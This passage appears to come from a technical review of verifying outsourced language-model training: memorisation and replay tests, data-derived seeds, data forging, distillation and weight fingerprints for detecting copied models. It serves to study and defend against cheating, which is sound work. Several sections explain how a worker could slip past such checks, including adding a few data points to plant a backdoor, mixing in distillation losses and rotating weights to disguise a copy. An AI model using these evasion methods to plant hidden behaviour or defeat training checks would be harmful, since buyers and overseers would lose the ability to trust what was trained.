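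Training once on a document the model had never seen raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average, compared with the paired document left out of training. This is too little to identify individual documents. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents found only 3.8% of the used ones. But 13 pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the model from before this training stage instead of the control run. Since a stretch between checkpoints usually contains thousands of documents, a verifier can still test it with a small sample.

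The strength of the evidence depends on when the worker used a document. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates raised the log-probability per token by 0.084 at their peak, compared with 0.022 for those inserted after update 20,000. A verifier therefore needs larger samples late in training. The increase also fades, with 68% of the peak remaining after 1,000 to 2,000 updates and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar rise and decline for passages inserted 256 times.

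If the validation set contained a different kind of text from the ordered data, a worker who trained on similar documents instead of the ordered ones could pass. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.042 because the model had trained on other papers, which was more than the extra 0.023 from training on a particular paper. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the validation set at random from the ordered dataset.

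### How much data could the worker have skipped?

The verifier can use the jumps to set an upper limit on the share of a stretch that the worker skipped. Skipped points should behave like validation points, since the model trained on neither. The verifier picks a low cut-off, such as the value that 10% of validation points fall below, and counts how many claimed training points fall below it. The limit is

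λ = (share of claimed points below the cut-off) / (share of validation points below the cut-off)

Suppose 4% of claimed points and 10% of validation points fall below the cut-off. If the worker skipped a share κ of the claimed points, about 10% of the skipped points should fall below it too. That is κ × 10% of all claimed points, which can't exceed the 4% observed, so κ is at most about 40%.

The true share of skipped data may be much lower than 40%, because some points fall below the cut-off even after honest training. If 4% normally do, the worker may have skipped nothing. If only 1% normally do, the same result suggests that about a third of the data is missing. With 1,000 sampled training points, sampling error alone could also move the 40% by about 12 percentage points either way.

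In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch and sampled 1% of the data. Over 20 random seeds, λ consistently distinguished complete stretches from those with missing data, even when only 5% was missing. It also gave tight limits for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million. For the 1-billion-weight model, λ was only about 5% on complete data even when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the test doesn't need frequent checkpoints.

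### Which forgeries do the tests catch?

Choi and colleagues combined the memorisation tests with a check on how far the weights move between checkpoints, a check for sudden changes in validation loss, and replay of suspicious stretches and some random ones. They tried four forgeries on GPT-2:

| Forgery | What the worker does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
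| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints on a straight line between two models | No memory of the data claimed for each checkpoint |
| Added data | Trains on undeclared data as well | An unusually large weight change, then replay |
| Skipped data | Leaves out part of the declared data | A high value of λ, then replay |

To test interpolation, the researchers spaced the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss looked normal, but checking a 1% sample of the data still exposed them. A worker could fix this by training each invented checkpoint on its claimed data. But because the worker doesn't know which data points the verifier will sample, they would have to train on most of the data and would save little computation.

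The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra texts to test. Replay detected it, even when the added data was computer code equal to 5% of one stretch, but the verifier has to replay the right stretch. If the worker adds data throughout the run, a few random choices will probably find some. A large addition in one place produces a visible jump in the weights, unless the worker hides it by skipping an equal amount of declared data. λ may then reveal the gap. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection.

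This is a serious gap for a buyer worried about planted behaviour, because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Liu and Sharma tested the memorisation method against their own system and found that it could not reliably detect added data. Su and colleagues adapted the memorisation score to ten-step stretches of fine-tuning and let a worker push Qwen3-4B towards chosen wrong answers. The worker changed 86% of the answers, the same share as with no check. However, that experiment used only the memorisation score, and the full method would also have replayed some stretches.

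Liu and Sharma instead have the training software record fingerprints of the data and weights at every step, and replay about 1% of the steps. A verifier can then check whether the worker used a particular text or left it out. Their tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and recording made training at most 19% slower in the main tests. The practical version works only if the worker can't tamper with a checking program that runs on their own machine.

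The memorisation tests require little computation. For each stretch, the verifier computes four losses, each on a sample 1% of the stretch's size: two on the claimed data, at the checkpoints before and after the stretch, one on validation data, and one on training data from other stretches. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. Replaying just one of the GPT-2 run's 18 stretches would add another 5.6%.

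Choi and colleagues call their method an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure. A worker might combine several forgeries, or briefly use a lower learning rate than reported to shrink a suspicious weight change. Nobody knows whether either tactic would work without harming the model.

### How do you stop the worker choosing a convenient start or data order?

Even if every step is genuine, a worker might start near a copied model or arrange the data so that training leads to it. Choi and colleagues remove both choices by calculating the random seed from the dataset:

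s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d_1 to d_n are the data points, ∘ joins the hashes, and r is a random number. Public programs turn s into the starting weights and the data order, and the last items in that order become the validation set.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. This makes it very hard to design a document that pushes the model in a chosen direction. The forger would need to know the weights when the model reaches the document, but editing the document changes those weights. A document that had the desired effect on almost any weights would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to make one.

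The verifier can recompute the starting weights and the data order exactly, then use memorisation to test whether the worker followed that order. If they did, more than half of the points from the latest stretch of training should show a jump in memorisation above the median for all the training data. If the order is false, each point has an even chance of being above the median. At least 60 out of 100 points would then be above it by luck about 3% of the time, and at least 600 out of 1,000 less than one time in a billion.

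The worker chooses r so that honest researchers can try several seeds, but this also gives a cheat many attempts. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the extra attempts won't help. Even a layer of ten neurons can be reordered in 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does. Training from a reordered start leads to an end point reordered in the same way, and both versions are equally likely. If the possible end points are far apart, a random start has almost no chance of leading to a particular one. The argument fails for simple models whose training runs all end in the same place. A buyer can avoid relying on the argument by choosing r after the worker has committed to the data.

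Fixing the order is harder than it sounds because ordinary data-loading software may change it when the number of processors changes. Donaghy and colleagues solved this for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They calculate the order from the seed and the list of data files, so it doesn't depend on how many machines do the training. They also made the arithmetic identical across different hardware. Anyone can therefore rebuild the data for a given step and replay that step bit for bit on one ordinary machine.

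For outsourced fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues propose that the customer publish a Merkle root of the dataset before training, a single hash that later lets someone prove that a document belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest. Their prototype checks the hashes and positions of the recorded batches, but it doesn't yet prove that those batches came from the committed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes runs with a published dataset commitment, a fingerprint of the starting weights and a public seed for choosing batches.

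These commitments require data that exist before training. Choi and colleagues can calculate a new seed whenever a large new batch of data arrives, but their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training.

A random data order also leaves a trace in the finished model, because models memorize later training data better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the correlation between the probability a model assigns to each training text and when that text appeared in training. An unrelated model should show no correlation except by chance, whatever the texts are about. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, all but six showed a correlation that had at most about a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance.

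The test was designed for developers who want to trace models derived from their own. A buyer who set the data order could also use the test to check a delivered model, without needing any checkpoints. An untouched copy of someone else's model should fail, but a copy that the worker trained further on the ordered data would probably pass.

### Could two different datasets explain the same weights?

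Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a person can forge a training record to make it look as if the model was trained on different data, which is called data forging. The forger keeps the real checkpoints but replaces some batches with others that produce almost the same update. To find a replacement, the forger draws many random batches from the permitted data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original.

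The usual motive for data forging is to deny having used personal data, or to claim to have removed that data from a model without retraining. Forging saves a hired worker no training compute, but it could hide what the model learned from. Thudi and colleagues proved that if both datasets come from the same source, a close match becomes almost certain as batches grow very large. This makes sense because the average gradient varies less in a larger batch.

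Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier with the original hardware, software and seeds can replay training exactly and reject any error. Known forgeries always leave some error, so this check would catch them. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider exact replay unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware. They instead compared forging errors with the noise in honest replays, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights.

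When the forger replaced an entire batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect, because the error in bfloat16 was between one and ten times the honest noise. A forger might therefore be able to deny using a single document, but these methods couldn't disguise training on an entirely different dataset.

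The result depends on a well-chosen threshold. For a small digit classifier, replays on one type of graphics card differed by about 10^−8, but an honest run from another type could differ by up to 10^−6. A verifier who set the threshold by testing only their own card would reject that honest worker. Raising the threshold to accept both would also let a forger's checkpoints differ from the replay by 100 times as much.

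Some researchers have asked how common suitable replacement data could be. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all data points whose gradient is within a distance ε of the original's. Under certain assumptions about the model, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this limit by a factor of ten billion. Drawing a suitable replacement at random is then practically impossible.

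Dixit and colleagues conclude that forged data must look unusual and that statistical tests could find them, but this doesn't follow from the small volume alone. The set also includes very slightly altered copies of the original example, which can look normal. A forger can also search for a match instead of drawing data at random. Suliman and colleagues found that there may be infinitely many exact matches, but that it is hard to find one made of valid data, such as pictures with permitted pixel values. They conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

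A committed data order makes forging harder because the forger can't choose which examples go into each batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lists control over this sampling as one of two known approaches to forging. Under the seed rule of Choi and colleagues, a different dataset would have its own fixed order, and the forger would need every batch in that order to match the real updates.

### Who gets to see the data?

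The verifier needs the training data, code and checkpoints, which the worker may regard as trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest protecting them by having the worker give the verifier only hashes and load the files onto an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between countries, where replay and memorisation tests are run in a data centre that both sides trust.

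Replay also requires suitable hardware, which a small buyer may not have. Choi and colleagues suggest that the worker could rerun a chosen stretch of training with more frequent checkpoints, much as in a Verde dispute, until the verifier had a stretch short enough to replay. They leave designing this procedure to future work.

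## Would a real distillation run pass the tests meant for ordinary training?

A distillation run can start from random weights and use only real gradient steps, so it can pass tests for invented weights or skipped steps. Other tests may expose it, depending on what the student learns from. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, the worker has used a different loss from the one the buyer ordered, and replay can reveal this. If it learns from text the teacher generated, the loss is the ordinary one and only the data differ.

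No published study appears to have tried the trajectory checks on a student that learned from a teacher. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that "distillation-based spoofing" never succeeded against its replay scheme, but in that experiment the cheat changed some weights or the training process. The term comes from Jia and colleagues, who used it for any altered copy of a model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test distillation either.

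### How each substitution fares

In the table, "measured" means someone has tried that kind of cheating against that kind of test, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the test works. The last two rows describe the same training but different claims about the data.

| What the worker did | Test for a random start | Replay with the declared data and ordinary loss | Statistics of the path | Memory of the declared data |
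|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights and invented a history from a random start | Passes (inferred) | Fails if the verifier checks the join (measured) | Crude inventions fail, careful ones can pass (measured) | Fails (measured) |
| Trained from existing weights and called them a random draw | Fails (measured) | Passes (inferred) | Unclear; small early updates may look odd (inferred) | Passes (inferred) |
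| Distilled on the ordered data with soft labels | Passes (inferred) | Fails if the threshold is tight (inferred) | Probably passes (inferred) | May fail (inferred) |
| Trained on teacher-written text, declared the ordered text | Passes (inferred) | Fails (measured for added data) | Probably passes (inferred) | Fails (measured for skipped data) |
| Trained on teacher-written text and declared that text, but not who wrote it | Passes (inferred) | Passes (inferred) | Passes (inferred) | Passes (inferred) |

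Choosing the random seed late helps against copying but not against distillation. Zhao and colleagues compute the seed from the latest block of a blockchain and the worker's identity, so a worker can't reuse an earlier run or someone else's. But a teacher's answers to the specified training data don't depend on the seed, so the worker can collect them in advance and use them with any starting weights and any data order.

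### When the teacher changes the loss

Suppose a picture belongs to one of three classes, and the student currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the standard loss, the gradient for the student's raw scores is its probabilities minus the target. The true label is the first class, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

- True label: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2)
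- Teacher: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1)

The two gradients point in nearly the same direction, with an angle of about 7 degrees between them (a cosine of 0.99). But the first has length 0.62 and the second 0.24, a 2.5-fold difference. If the worker takes one step of plain gradient descent on this picture, the two possible updates to the weights of the network's last layer differ by the same angle and ratio.

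Checking direction alone would therefore accept the distilled step, but checking distance can reject it. The gradients are 0.37 apart, more than the length of the shorter one, so the step fails the scaled threshold of Fang and colleagues even at their loose setting of α = 1. Under the similar rule of Nguyen and colleagues, the error is 0.61, so the step would pass at their looser thresholds.

Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, derive a formula that explains the gap:

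distilled gradient = student's ordinary gradient − λ · teacher's ordinary gradient

Here λ is the teacher's share of the loss, which is 1 in the example. The teacher's ordinary gradient is its error on the true label, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The formula is exact for the raw scores and for linear models, and approximate for the weights of a deep network. A replay with the ordered loss leaves out the second term, so the size of the replay error depends on how far the teacher's predictions are from the labels. If the teacher gives the correct label nearly all the probability, there is almost nothing to detect, but the student also learns almost nothing beyond the labels.

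The worker can make the gap smaller by mixing the two losses. With λ = 0.2, the gradient in the example becomes (−0.44, 0.26, 0.18), and the error falls to 14% of that gradient's length. This passes the scaled threshold at α = 1 and fails at α = 0.1. Even a small share of distillation can help the student. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a share of 0.2 improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.8% with a teacher that was the same size as the student and trained on 80 billion tokens.

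Large batches can also hide the difference. Suppose that among many similar pictures, the true labels occur exactly as often as the teacher predicts. The average gradient from the true labels is then

0.7 · (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) + 0.2 · (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) + 0.1 · (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1)

This is the gradient from the teacher's probabilities. With 100 such pictures in a batch, the typical gap between the two is about 28% of the teacher gradient's length, down from 153% for the single picture above. Real batches contain different pictures, so the effect will usually be weaker, but it is still a reason to doubt any loose threshold.

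The Adam optimiser also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a run whose gradients are all 2.5 times shorter moves about as far as an ordinary one. If the replay starts from the worker's saved running averages, the first few steps should be too large, but the averages then adjust, so a long stretch could hide much of the difference in gradient length.

Exact replay avoids all of these problems. Zhao and colleagues fix the data, loss, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, starting weights and random seed before training. The verifier then replays a few random stretches of training and accepts only an identical result, though because machines can round differently, they suggest using high precision and allowing a very small tolerance. In their tests on two small image classifiers, each run had 1,000 stretches, and a single check was enough to catch any attack that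 falsified all of them, as a worker who distilled throughout would.

Distilling only part of the run gives the worker a better chance of passing, but it doesn't pay under these rules. Suppose the buyer pays twice what ordinary training costs, and distillation saves 60% of that cost, as in the earlier example with free teacher outputs. A worker who distils a share s of the stretches saves 0.3s of the payment. One random check catches them with probability s, so on average they lose s of the payment, which is more than they save, even without a fine. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously assume that a false stretch costs nothing to produce. Neither calculation covers a worker who distils because ordinary training keeps failing, since that worker may have no honest result to sell.

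The worker could instead give the verifier the real training program. If the student was trained on soft labels, that program has to load either the teacher or a file of the teacher's probabilities, and a buyer who reads the program can find the code that does this. The same is true if the student writes text and the teacher grades it.

### Do distilled runs look different?

If the contract doesn't specify the loss function, or the verifier lacks the resources to replay the training run, the buyer would need other evidence that a teacher model was used. Researchers comparing distilled and ordinary runs for other reasons have found differences between them.

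The final loss is the easiest to compare. Lu and Liu kept the data order and seed the same and changed only the teacher's part in the training. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on unseen text of the same kind as the training data. Depending on the teacher, their student with 1.7 billion weights ended between 2.9% worse and 4.3% better than the ordinary model. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 12.2, or a loss of about 2.50, so the best teacher lowered the loss by only about 0.04. Another ordinary model of the same size, trained on as many tokens with a different seed, reached 12.1. A verifier with an honest reference run could therefore notice the strongest effects, but many of the weaker ones would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different seed. If the contract leaves the learning rate open, better tuning could also explain a lower loss.

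The loss curve in the worker's log isn't much help either, because a worker who distilled the model can log the ordinary loss instead of the distillation loss. The two losses have different scales, so logging the distillation loss would reveal that there was a teacher. Computing the ordinary loss takes almost no extra compute, since the student's probabilities are already available at every step.

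Distillation can also make gradients less noisy, since the teacher's gradient on a batch contains some of the same random variation as the student's and cancels part of it. Safaryan and colleagues measured this on a linear classifier that sorted CIFAR-10 pictures using features from an existing network. The teacher was an ordinary classifier of the same design. Averaged over three runs, the gradients varied less between batches with distillation than without. For models whose loss has a single lowest point, they calculate how much noise remains with the best choice of λ, as a fraction of the noise in ordinary training:

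1 − ρ² · (1 − β) / (1 + β/γ)

ρ is the correlation between the teacher's gradients and those of the best possible model, β is the part of the teacher's gradient that is the same for every batch, as a share of its mean squared length, and γ is the learning rate. With ρ = 0.8, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, about 47% of the noise remains. A perfect teacher would remove all of it, and a poor one almost none.

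Low gradient noise would be weak evidence of distillation, because doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient, so an honest worker with larger batches could look like a distiller. The verifier would also need closely spaced checkpoints to see the noise. None of the statistics discussed earlier was designed to find gradients with too little noise. The effective signal that Nguyen and colleagues use doesn't change when every entry of the gradient shrinks by the same factor, and their check rejects only values that are too low. Their detector also uses the length of the gradient, which might reveal a distilled run. VERITRAIN's autoencoder would probably accept a distilled run, since shorter updates tend to have smaller reconstruction errors.

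The largest difference is in memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Pythia model on a million passages of web text to use as the teacher. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model on the same passages, one normally and one on the teacher's probabilities. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

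| Models and data | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia text | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The Pythia result on web text is well outside the sampling error, which is less than 0.01 percentage points for each model. The validation losses were 2.87 and 2.85, so memorisation separated the two models far better than loss did. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference in memorisation to the targets. Ordinary training rewards a small model for giving the real next token a high probability even where it can't predict the text well, while soft labels let it spread probability over several tokens.

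No single memorisation cut-off works for all models, since the distilled Qwen model memorised more than the ordinary Pythia model. A verifier would need an honest run of the same architecture, on the same data and for the same number of epochs, for comparison. With three honest runs, they could also check whether the model had memorised particular passages. All three ordinary Pythia models memorised 494 passages that none of the three distilled ones did. These passages are no use for testing other architectures, because the researchers found no overlap between the passages that Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 memorised.

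All of these students also began from pretrained weights. The experiment closest to training from scratch continued Pythia's original training from a late checkpoint. In that experiment, the distilled model memorised 0.06% of the passages and the ordinarily trained one memorised 0.27%. We don't know whether the gap would be as large in a run from random weights. A worker could probably narrow the gap by mixing in the ordinary loss or by lowering the temperature, since higher temperatures reduced memorisation.

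The same effect might make a distillation run fail the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues. If the worker uses only the teacher's probabilities, the loss never includes the real next token. If the teacher wasn't trained on that text either, the student is unlikely to memorise its exact wording, and the worker might appear to have skipped data. Adding the ordinary loss should restore much of the memorisation.

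None of these three comparisons measured whether the models' internal representations differ.

### When the teacher writes the data

Every replay test repeats the same calculation:

W(t+1) = U(W(t), B(t), M)

The training program's inputs include the batch of data and the settings, but not who wrote the data. If a person and a teacher model wrote the same text, training on it would produce exactly the same weights. A test that uses only the weights, the data file and the code therefore can't tell from the training itself which of them wrote the text, even if the verifier replays every step bit for bit.

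The training record of a distillation run is true, so the worker passes the tests of Choi and colleagues without faking anything. Hashing the data before training doesn't expose the distillation, because the worker can have the teacher write the text first and then hash it. Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer choose a dataset and procedure before committing to them, and state that their system does not verify how the trainer made that choice.

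A worker who labels the buyer's pictures can turn soft labels into ordinary-looking data. If the existing model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the worker draws one of them at random with those probabilities and trains on it. As the calculation for large batches showed, the average gradient is the same as when training on the probabilities themselves. The individual steps are noisier, but the file contains one label per picture and the training uses the ordinary loss.

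Low memorisation doesn't reliably reveal this kind of training either. Borkar and colleagues also had the teacher continue the first 50 tokens of each passage and trained a student on the results with the ordinary loss. This student memorised 0.07% of the passages, as few as the one trained on probabilities. But that figure appears to measure memorisation of the original web text, and the student never saw most of that text, only the opening of each passage. A verifier here would test the declared text, which the teacher wrote. The student trained on that text in the ordinary way, so there is no clear reason to expect unusually low memorisation.

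### Which contract terms make a difference?

If the buyer supplies the data and fixes its hash before training, a worker who trains on teacher-written text will fail the hash check if they declare that text. If they declare the buyer's data instead, replaying the training on it won't reproduce their run. The buyer also has to specify the loss, because otherwise the worker can declare a soft-label run on the buyer's data and still comply. With both fixed, the worker can only add a small amount of teacher-written text, in a few stretches of training that the verifier doesn't replay.

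If the worker collects the data, the contract can require the source of each document, the raw downloads, and the scripts that processed them. The buyer can then download a random sample again and compare it with the worker's copies. Archived copies from before capable language models existed are especially good evidence, though a model trained only on old text will lack recent knowledge. The buyer can check labels by paying someone else to label a sample, but agreement proves little if the teacher model is as accurate as people are.

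Naming a public dataset does not rule out a teacher, because the dataset may contain model-written text. Nemotron-CC-v2, one of the datasets in the memorisation experiments, is synthetic, and recent web crawls contain chatbot text. Any limit on model-written text therefore has to be one that a worker can meet, and the contract should say whether human text that a model has rewritten or translated counts towards it.

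## Can the finished weights show that a model was copied?

A buyer without a training record can still compare the delivered weights with those of a model the worker may have copied. This can expose a plain copy or a hidden warm start, because separately trained models end up with very different weights even if they followed the same recipe.

Verifiers set replay thresholds using a reference distance, which measures how far apart the weights of independently trained models end up. Fang and colleagues found an average distance of 71.5 across 30 pairs of ResNet-20 models. The weights of one finished model, treated as a single vector, have a length of only about 55.5. For ResNet-50, the distance was 58.1 and the length was 44.6. The distances varied by only about 0.2, so the models consistently ended up far apart.

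Two vectors of length 55.5 at right angles to each other would be 78.5 apart, so the independent ResNet-20 models were close to perpendicular. Their cosine was 0.17, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In so many dimensions, two models are very unlikely to be close together by chance, so a small distance is strong evidence of a shared origin. A large distance is much weaker evidence of separate origins, because a worker can create one without any training.

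### How can a worker disguise a copy?

Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = 3 · relu(2x) + 5 · relu(−x)

Swapping the two units gives 5 · relu(−x) + 3 · relu(2x), which is the same function, but the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3). As vectors, the two lists are 5.1 apart and each has length 6.2, so a direct comparison would make these identical networks look as if they had little in common. A layer of a language model has thousands of units that can be reordered in this way.

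*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes that don't affect a model's outputs. A worker can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust every matrix that reads or writes them, or scale one matrix up and the next one down. The worker can also replace the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale values between the main layers, and adjust the matrices that follow to compensate.

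Copied weights can also go into a different architecture. *FNF* (2026) calls this weight repackaging and cites SOLAR-10.7B, an openly derived model that expands the 32 layers of Mistral-7B to 48. Any test that compares layer 30 of one model with layer 30 of the other would fail here.

### How do you test whether two models started independently?

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent, which they take to hold if the models started from independent random weights. Two models trained on the same data can be independent in this sense, and so can a teacher and a student trained on its outputs. A model and its fine-tuned version are dependent, as are two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor.

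To get a p-value, they use the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary:

1. Shuffle the hidden units of the suspected source at random, to make a copy that computes the same function. Repeat this T times.
2. Measure how similar the delivered model is to the source and to each shuffled copy.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the source) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, the delivered model is no more likely to resemble the source with its units in their original order than with them shuffled. If it was fine-tuned from the source, its unit 57 will still resemble the source's unit 57, and every shuffle will make the match worse. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

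The p-value is exact if the random initialization and the training procedure treat all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition. A buyer who knows how the source model was trained can therefore trust a low p-value without trusting the worker.

A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with its most similar partner in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether the pairing follows the original order. If unit i is paired with unit π(i) and the layer has h units, the rank correlation is

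r = 1 − 6 · Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h · (h² − 1))

A perfect match gives r = 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. A standard formula turns each layer's r into a p-value, and another combines the p-values across layers. This can produce extremely small p-values without thousands of shuffles.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent. The tests detected all 69. The fast versions gave each of them a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10^−308, about the smallest number the software could handle. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

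A cut-off of 0.01 would by design flag about 1% of honest models. A buyer who checks a delivery against 1,000 open models would then get about ten matches by chance, which is too many. The buyer can instead use a cut-off of one in a billion, which still catches every dependent pair in this experiment.

Further training did not hide the connection. Llemma, one of the dependent models, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2 itself. Comparing outputs worked much worse. Code Llama, which is derived from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token probabilities than two independent models did.

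As a control, the researchers trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset with different random starts and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, using four tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many comparisons.

### What if the worker shuffled the units?

The tests above fail if the worker disguises the copy. On a rotated copy of Llama 2, the fast tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, although the copy produced exactly the same outputs as the original.

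Zhu and colleagues' remedy relies on the structure of the feed-forward layers in most current language models. Each hidden unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies the two results. A worker who moves a unit has to move both sets together. The verifier therefore runs text through both models, pairs their units once by gate values and again by up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree if one model is a disguised copy of the other, whatever the new order of its units, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are independent.

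This statistic has not been proven to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs. It was below 2.2 × 10^−308 for all the dependent pairs and for the rotated copies. The researchers also imitated a determined cheat by replacing feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time. They trained each replacement from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The statistic for the replaced layer was still below 10^−170 in 31 of the 32 cases. In the remaining case, where the new layer reproduced the outputs poorly, it was about 10^−26.

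The test can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another, which helps with pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by removing layers and units from Llama 3.1-8B. The test traced all 28 layers of the smaller model to their sources, even though pruning had cut each feed-forward layer from 14,336 units to 8,192. It traced 13 of the 16 layers in the 1-billion-weight version.

A positive result on any of these tests could mean that the delivered model came from the suspected source, that the suspected source came from the delivered model, or that both came from a third model. If the contract required training from scratch, the buyer would need release dates or a training record to tell which happened.

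### How good are the newest fingerprints?

A weight fingerprint is a quantity computed from a model's weights that stays recognisable after someone trains the model further or disguises it. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two models, starting with their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. It finds the reordering and sign changes that best line up the two sets of embeddings, applies these to two of the matrices in each attention layer, and scores the matrices' similarity with a measure that rotation doesn't affect. This takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

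In tests, the scores perfectly separated 60 pairs of base and derived models from 90 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs averaged below 0.5% similarity, with a maximum of 1.5%. The derived models included one trained on 5.5 trillion further tokens.

The margin was narrow in one case, though. Zeng and colleagues found that most derived pairs were hundreds of standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, but Llama 3.2-1B and the larger Llama 3 model it was pruned from were only 12 away. Their similarity was just under 4%, not far above the 1.5% of an unrelated pair. The test also raised no false alarms on 90 unrelated pairs, but that can't rule out a false alarm rate of a few percent, especially since the pairs came from only 20 models.

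Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate a p-value instead of a score. They find the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, then measure how closely it resembles a simple reordering. If the embeddings have n dimensions and the resemblance is c (at most n), the p-value is roughly at most

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

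The factor n! accounts for the search through every possible order. For n = 896, the result is meaningful only if c exceeds about 102.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with new ones, initialized at zero and using a different vocabulary, then trained the whole model further. After 1.64 billion tokens, the test statistic c was 94.5, which was not significant. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10^−4750, because the inherited layers had pulled the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. A worker who stopped training early could evade this check, but the inherited layers could still be compared with those of the original model.

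Adding random noise does little to hide copying. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings, the resemblance stayed above 99% of its maximum, while both models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell almost to the level of random guessing.

The chance of a false accusation is far higher than a p-value of 10^−4750, because the p-value covers only coincidence and leaves out errors such as a mislabelled file. It also assumes that the best rotation between two independent models is completely random.

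Results for older methods depend heavily on the test set. HuRef compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under simple disguises. REEF compares the models' internal activations. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses only how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer. LeaFBench is a public benchmark for such methods. The table gives the share of derived models each method detected when it falsely flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

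| Method | Zeng and colleagues' 150 pairs | LeaFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 100% | – |
| Zhang and Goldstein | – | 100% |
| HuRef | 87% | 94% |
| *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* | 75% | 99% |
| REEF | 30% | 63% |

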